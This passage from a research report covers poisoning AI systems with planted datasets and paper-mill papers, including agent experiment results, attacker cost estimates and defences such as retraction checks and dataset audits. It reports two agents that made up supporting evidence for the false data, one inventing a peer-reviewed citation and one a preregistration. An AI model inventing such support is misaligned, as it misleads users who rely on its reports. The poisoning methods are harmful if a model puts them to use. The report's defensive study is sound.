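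Many of the attacks that failed did so because the agent never downloaded the false dataset. This happened in 71 of 183 failures, a total inferred from the percentages. Some agents searched for a single word such as "fertility" and got so many results that the false dataset was lost among them. Others used such specific searches that it didn't come up.

The wording of the request also affected how often agents reached a false conclusion. They did so in 61.33% of runs with the shortest request, compared with 26.67% when the request asked for critical analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues emphasise that agents given the critical request downloaded the false dataset less often (76.67% of runs, compared with 90.67%). But that explains only about a quarter of the improvement. Among runs in which the agent downloaded the dataset, the share with a false conclusion fell from about 68% to 35%.

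However, critical requests did not make the agents significantly better at noticing manipulation. More often, an agent set the data aside because it didn't suit the analysis the request called for. A user who asks for rigorous work may therefore get a better answer by luck, since an attacker could design a dataset to fit the more demanding methods. In a follow-up experiment, instructing agents to check where each dataset came from worked much better.

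The attack succeeded most often on the topic of motivation and generative AI, at 68.9%, and least often on self-driving cars, at 35.6%. Research on the first topic is recent and its findings are disputed, so the models probably had only weak priors about it. Two of the three requests about self-driving cars included a warning that the accident records might not be comparable, which was the weakness the attack exploited with false data.

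### How realistic the agent experiments were

To avoid spreading false data, Gyevnár and colleagues kept their datasets in private repositories on four popular sharing platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle. They gave the agents a search tool that covered private and public datasets and made the private ones look public. They told the agents to use this tool before searching the rest of the web.

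That instruction probably made the agents more likely to find the false data. The researchers think the effect was small, because each search returned many datasets and the agents had to choose among them. In a few trial runs without the instruction, the agents still searched for datasets. This suggests that agents will look for data unprompted, but it doesn't show that they would have found this particular dataset among everything on the web. The 84.22% download rate may therefore overstate how often agents would download the false data in ordinary use.

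The search tool matters much less once an agent has downloaded the false dataset. In the 379 runs where this happened, the attacker fully succeeded in 223, or about 59%. That rate is the better one to apply to other settings, although newer models have since replaced all three of those tested. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reports. Its scores agreed well with those of a researcher who checked 45 runs by hand (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

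All five topics were contested social questions, and all the data came in tables. Models may have stronger priors in medicine or physics, which would help them detect implausible results. But false data in a specialised field could be harder for both the agent and its user to recognise. The experiments also ended with the agent's report. A scientist who knew the subject might have questioned the result before publishing it, so the 49.56% is not an estimate of how many false papers would follow.

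False papers could strengthen such an attack. Some agents dropped the altered dataset because it had not been peer reviewed, and a published paper describing the data would remove that objection. In one run, an agent made up such support, claiming that a peer-reviewed paper about the original dataset also cited the altered one. In another, an agent wrongly said the altered data came from a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan in advance. At the paper-mill prices used earlier, publishing a paper to accompany a false dataset would cost about $3,000, and the attacker might need only one.

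## How developers and users can defend models

Defenders can't rely on noticing an attack by its size, because one false dataset can mislead a research agent and a few hundred papers can outnumber everything else written about an obscure compound. Developers have several chances to stop a false paper before training, and both developers and users have another chance when a system gives an answer.

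### Choosing and weighting sources

A developer can favour trusted sources by using their text more often, as Ai2 did when it repeated its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. Suppose that all the true papers on a topic come from trusted sources and the developer uses each one w times, while the false papers come from elsewhere and appear once. The false share of the text is then

f / (f + w × t)

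where f and t are again the numbers of false and true papers. With 250 false papers and 20 true ones, using the true papers seven times reduces the false share from 93% to 64%. Reaching 50% would take more than 12 repetitions. Leaving out the untrusted sources altogether would work better, but only if the attacker had failed to get any papers into the trusted ones. Extra weight for established journals or highly cited papers would have increased the influence of the ghostwritten glyphosate review.

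Developers can't rely on the model to weigh sources itself. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned false claims equally well whether the documents credited them to famous institutions or to nobody. Models may also be poor judges of a paper's quality. Thelwall asked three open models whether papers from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Depending on the model and journal, 58% to almost 100% of the answers were yes. Thelwall checked 30 of the papers by hand and found the supposed errors plausible in only two. A developer who removed every paper that these models criticised would discard most papers, although the leading models may judge papers better.

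Adding missing evidence is another option. Journals often don't publish null results, in which a study finds no effect. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the resulting distortion as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are actually true or hold up when others repeat the study. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% as successful, and cites a project that replicated about 36% of 100 studies:

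gap = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

This is a rough estimate, partly because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Chauhan proposes building databases of null results for training models. If somebody planted the claim that a drug works, unpublished trials in which the drug failed would be the best evidence against the claim. Adding those trials to the training data would raise t without excluding anyone's work.

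Developers can also limit a system's searches to an approved collection. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that hospitals still need to test whether such a collection is current and whether the system's answers represent its sources accurately.

### Removing retracted papers before training

A developer can remove retracted papers by comparing the DOIs in a corpus with a list of retractions. Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for most publishers, acquired Retraction Watch's database in 2023 and made it free to use. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports that Crossref's own records, which come from publishers, had 14,000 retractions at the time and Retraction Watch's had 43,000. Allowing for overlap, the total was around 50,000, so a developer who used only the publishers'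 records would have missed about 72% of them.

If text extraction has removed a paper's DOI, the developer has to match its title and year instead, as Gracia did when searching peS2o. A paper's preprint may have a different DOI and title, so removing the journal version can leave the claim in the corpus.

Removing retracted papers from the training corpus is one of the cheapest defences and removes little useful text, but it would hardly affect a campaign on an obscure topic. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill papers they checked. If journals retracted the same share of an attacker's 250 papers before the developer collected the corpus, 178 would remain. If there were 20 true papers on the topic, the false share of papers would fall only from 93% to 90%.

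| False papers removed | False papers left | False share with 20 true papers | False share with 6,000 true papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 93% | 4% |
| 28.7% | 178 | 90% | 3% |
| 90% | 25 | 56% | 0.4% |
| 99.2% | 2 | 9% | 0.03% |

The developer would have to find and remove all but two of the false papers to get their share below 10% on the obscure topic. On a subject as well studied as glyphosate, their share is below 10% even if the developer removes none.

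### Looking for clusters of claims

A publisher can compare only the manuscripts it receives or shares with other publishers, but a model developer has papers from hundreds of publishers in one place. Each year, the developer could therefore count how many new papers across a whole field support each claim.

Suppose that a claim normally gains two supporting papers a year and that the papers appear independently of each other. The probability of exactly k papers in a year is

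P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

The chance of ten or more papers on one claim in a year is about one in 21,500, so ten papers would look very suspicious. But a developer tracking a million such claims would still get about 46 false alarms a year by chance. Real discoveries would cause many more, so a person would have to check each cluster for other signs of fraud.

The developer could also reduce a cluster's influence without deciding whether it is fraudulent, by counting all the papers that analyse one dataset as a single source. If an attacker based 250 papers on the same public health survey, those papers would count as one source alongside 20 independent true papers, or about 5% of the total. This would also reduce the weight of honest papers that used the survey, and an attacker could avoid the rule by inventing separate data for each paper.

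No one knows how well any of these defences would work. Chaturvedi and colleagues found almost no tests of data poisoning designed for science, so developers have no standard way to compare defences. Checking documents one at a time is not enough, because harmful training data can pass content screening. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, most of the faulty code passed.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

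A developer may first notice a false claim in a model's answer. The simplest way to trace its source is to search the training data for the same words. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool does this for the institute's open models. An exact search would easily find a phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy", but could miss a claim that 250 papers each worded differently.

Searching by meaning, with the embeddings that retrieval systems use, would find more of those papers. However, it finds documents that agree with the answer, which may not be the ones that caused it. A method called influence functions tries to estimate the cause. For a model trained on n documents, it approximates how much harder the answer would be to predict if one document were missing:

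change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g_answerᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_document

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Each g is a gradient, which lists how the loss on that text would change if each parameter increased slightly. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A large positive result suggests that training on the document led the model to give that answer.

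H is far too large to compute exactly for a modern model, so researchers approximate it. Estimating the influence of one paper at a time can also miss an attack. Removing one of 250 planted papers that make the same claim would change very little, because the model would still learn the claim from the other 249. The developer therefore has to estimate the effect of the whole group, or train a second model without it, which is more reliable but much more expensive.

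Outsiders can't trace a closed model's answers to their sources, because the company doesn't reveal which documents it trained the model on. Chauhan argues for requiring developers to disclose their training corpora. That would let others search the corpora for retracted papers and suspicious clusters, but it would also show attackers which archives are worth targeting.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

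Besides poisoning medical models, Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks what a model has written. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs* describes the approach, which has three steps:

1. Software extracts medical phrases from the answer, such as a statement that a drug treats a disease.
2. It looks for a matching relation in a biomedical knowledge graph.
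3. If it finds no match, it flags the phrase as possible misinformation.

The filter needs only the answer, so it works with any model. NYU Langone Health, where the team is based, says it runs on consumer hardware in near real time and that people can see how it reached a result.

The team reported its performance with two standard measures, recall and F1, the second of which also depends on precision:

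recall = harmful passages flagged / all harmful passages

precision = harmful passages flagged / all passages flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall was 91.9% and F1 was 85.7%, which together imply a precision of about 80.3%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, which is probably a misprint because it would make F1 86.3%. At 80.3% precision, a test with 1,000 harmful passages would produce 919 correct flags, 81 misses and about 225 false alarms.

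In ordinary use, a smaller share of the filter's flags would be correct than in that test. If half the test passages were harmful, the filter wrongly flagged 22.5% of the harmless ones (225 passages). If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, roughly the rate reported for one of the poisoned models, only about 24% of the flagged answers would be harmful. A hospital could use the filter to send answers for review, but blocking every flagged answer would remove a lot of good advice.

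The filter should do well against an invented disease such as bixonimania, because a sound graph wouldn't contain it. But it would treat a genuine discovery the same way until someone added it to the graph. It could also miss harmful advice that doesn't contradict any listed relation, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait a week.

Other systems check each claim in an answer against retrieved papers. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) takes this approach because a single score for a long answer can hide one dangerous mistake. It also warns that a passage reporting a correlation can look like support for a claim without justifying it. Such a system would have even more trouble with a planted paper, which would state the claim outright.

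### When the graph itself is wrong

The main objection to such a filter is that it can't catch a false claim already in its graph. Even graphs maintained by experts depend on papers. The CTD, a database of how chemicals affect genes and diseases, takes all its curated interactions from papers listed in PubMed, according to *Aligning Biomedical Texts and Knowledge Graphs* (2026). Yang and colleagues showed how much damage one false abstract could do in a graph built by software.

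Curators of a knowledge graph can record the source of every relation, which is among the criteria in *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (2025). They can then delete relations that rest only on retracted papers, but this does not remove relations from poisoned papers that nobody has retracted.

Developers can also require stronger evidence before adding a relation to a graph. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* describes a graph that uses a language model to extract relations from PubMed abstracts and another model to check them, then weights the relations by their evidence. Three experts annotated 619 relations in 200 abstracts to test the extraction. This weighting would help against a single false abstract, but less against 250 papers that all reported large, well-designed trials, unless curators could tell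 that the trials had never happened.

In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, four language models read the same 9,978 abstracts with identical instructions and produced different graphs. Keeping only the relations on which models agree removes many misreadings, but it is unlikely to remove a false result that a paper states clearly, because every model should extract that result correctly.

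Human curators face the same difficulty, because they can confirm what a paper reports without knowing whether it is true. *A multi-view validation framework for LLM-generated knowledge graphs of chronic kidney disease* also notes that expert curation is slow and hard to scale. Curation is more practical for a narrow subject. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* tested a graph with links to its sources. A language model alone made unsupported statements in 11 of 78 answers, while the system using the graph made none in the same comparison. An unsupported statement may still be true, though, and an answer based on a planted paper would count as supported.

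The best reply to the objection may be that the graph can contain errors, as long as the model doesn't share them. A developer could check answers against a graph that curators completed before a suspected campaign began. That graph wouldn't contain the attacker's claim, but it would also lack any true findings from the same period.

### Live retraction checks

A system that searches the literature can check whether each paper has been retracted before using it. It can look up the paper's DOI through Crossref's free API, which combines retractions reported by publishers with those from Retraction Watch. The data include the date of each retraction and which of the two sources reported it. Retraction Watch checks each entry by hand and updates its file on working days.

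AI research assistants have been slow to use retraction data. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Consensus, an AI search engine for papers, cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. The company then began using data from Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August 2025 the search engine cited five of the same papers. Elicit, a rival, says it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted.

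*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. The tools had to answer five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best general chatbot answered all five correctly for eight papers, while none of the three specialised research tools did so for any paper. Under this strict scoring, a tool that had deleted a retracted paper from its database might have failed only because it couldn't summarise the paper. Tay ran a smaller test in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, asking several assistants about one famous retracted study.

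| Assistant | Known source of retraction data | Retracted papers cited without warning | Fully correct in Hammer's test | Result in Tay's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Retraction Watch, publishers and others | 18, later 5 | 0 of 15 | Not reported |
| Elicit | OpenAlex | 5 | Not tested | Flagged the retraction |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Unknown | 17 | Not tested | Flagged the retraction |
| SciSpace | Unknown | Not reported | 0 of 15 | Gave no warning |
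| Scopus AI | Unknown | Not reported | Not tested | Left the paper out |
| ChatGPT 5 | Unknown | Not reported | 8 of 15 | Not reported |

These products may have improved since they were tested. Hammer used the July 2025 version of Consensus, so the test may have missed its new data. A visible warning is more useful than leaving a retracted paper out, as Scopus AI did. Omitting the paper keeps it from influencing the answer, but a doctor who has already read it won't learn that it is unreliable.

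Even a live check can return outdated data. Pingoru's *Degraded service on REST API* (2026) records a delay in updating Crossref's Retraction Watch data that began on May 29, 2026. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends that tools show the date of their information and that users look up important papers in Retraction Watch's database or PubMed themselves.

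The check also covers only papers that a system looks up, not what the model learned in training. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or disputed papers 30 times each. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

### Auditing a dataset before using it

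Datasets rarely have retraction notices, so research agents need another way to decide which ones to trust. Gyevnár and colleagues tested two sets of instructions that any user can add without changing the model. The first, a "scientist persona", told the agent to be honest, critical and careful with statistics. The second added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible papers cite or use the dataset
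- whether it has signs of wider use, such as downloads, stars or citations
- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same topic
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose.

The team repeated its earlier experiment with the shortest requests, running each version 150 times across the same three agents and five topics.

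| Outcome | No added instructions | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings reached the report, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.33% |

The attacker fully succeeded, meaning that the agent reported false findings without a caveat, in 16.67% of runs with the persona alone and in none with the audit. The persona made agents more cautious about their conclusions, but they still analysed the false data nearly as often as before. The audit more often stopped them from using it. Agents also recognised possible manipulation, rather than blaming poor methods, in 58.67% of runs with the audit, compared with 14% with the persona.

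The 40% figure represents 60 of the 150 runs, but false findings reached the report in only 13, always with a caveat or some suspicion, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. No attack fully succeeded in the 150 runs, which is a strong result, though the true success rate could still be around 2%. The audit also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%, because they contained real statistical anomalies.

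Disagreement with other datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent would rate a dataset as high risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Citations and signs of popularity mattered less. This is encouraging, because buying a paper or creating fake accounts is easier than making false numbers agree with real ones. But the attacker in these experiments planted one dataset and didn't know about the audit. An attacker who knew about it could upload several false datasets that agreed with each other, and a new topic might have no real datasets to compare them with. Gyevnár and colleagues accept that attackers who combine several methods may require stronger defences.

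Using more than one agent also helped. Treating a dataset as suspect whenever any of the three agents flagged it raised detection to 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit. Running three agents costs more and would probably produce more false alarms.

### The cost of leaving papers out

Filters based on reputation would exclude many honest researchers. Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged a far larger share of cancer papers from China than from the United States, and many of its flags could be wrong. If a developer used those flags to choose training data, researchers whose papers were excluded might never find out. Excluding preprints would remove the newest findings, along with free versions of papers that crawlers can't otherwise read. During an outbreak of a new disease, most of the evidence may be in preprints.

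Excluding honest papers can also make a model easier to poison. Suppose a filter removes 225 of 250 false papers on an obscure tropical disease, but also removes 15 of the 20 true ones because they came from small hospitals in poor countries. False papers would make up 83% of those left (25 of 30), compared with 56% (25 of 45) if the filter had kept all the true papers. Little-studied topics need the most protection, and they may depend heavily on authors a reputation filter would reject.

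Weighting papers by citations favours old papers over new ones that refute them, because the old papers have had decades to collect citations and the new ones start with none. It would have given the glyphosate review more weight than Kaurov and Oreskes' criticism of it. Weighting papers by journal prestige would favour companies that can afford to place research in leading journals.

Developers can limit this harm by judging a paper's data and images rather than its author's country or email address. They can also give a doubtful paper less weight instead of deleting it, and let authors appeal. For a small topic, they could pay specialists to read every paper. At the $50 an hour used earlier, spending an hour on each of 270 papers would cost $13,500, about as much as an attacker would spend on 250 carefully checked preprints. But the attacker has to pay for only one topic, and the developer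 doesn't know which topic the attacker will choose.
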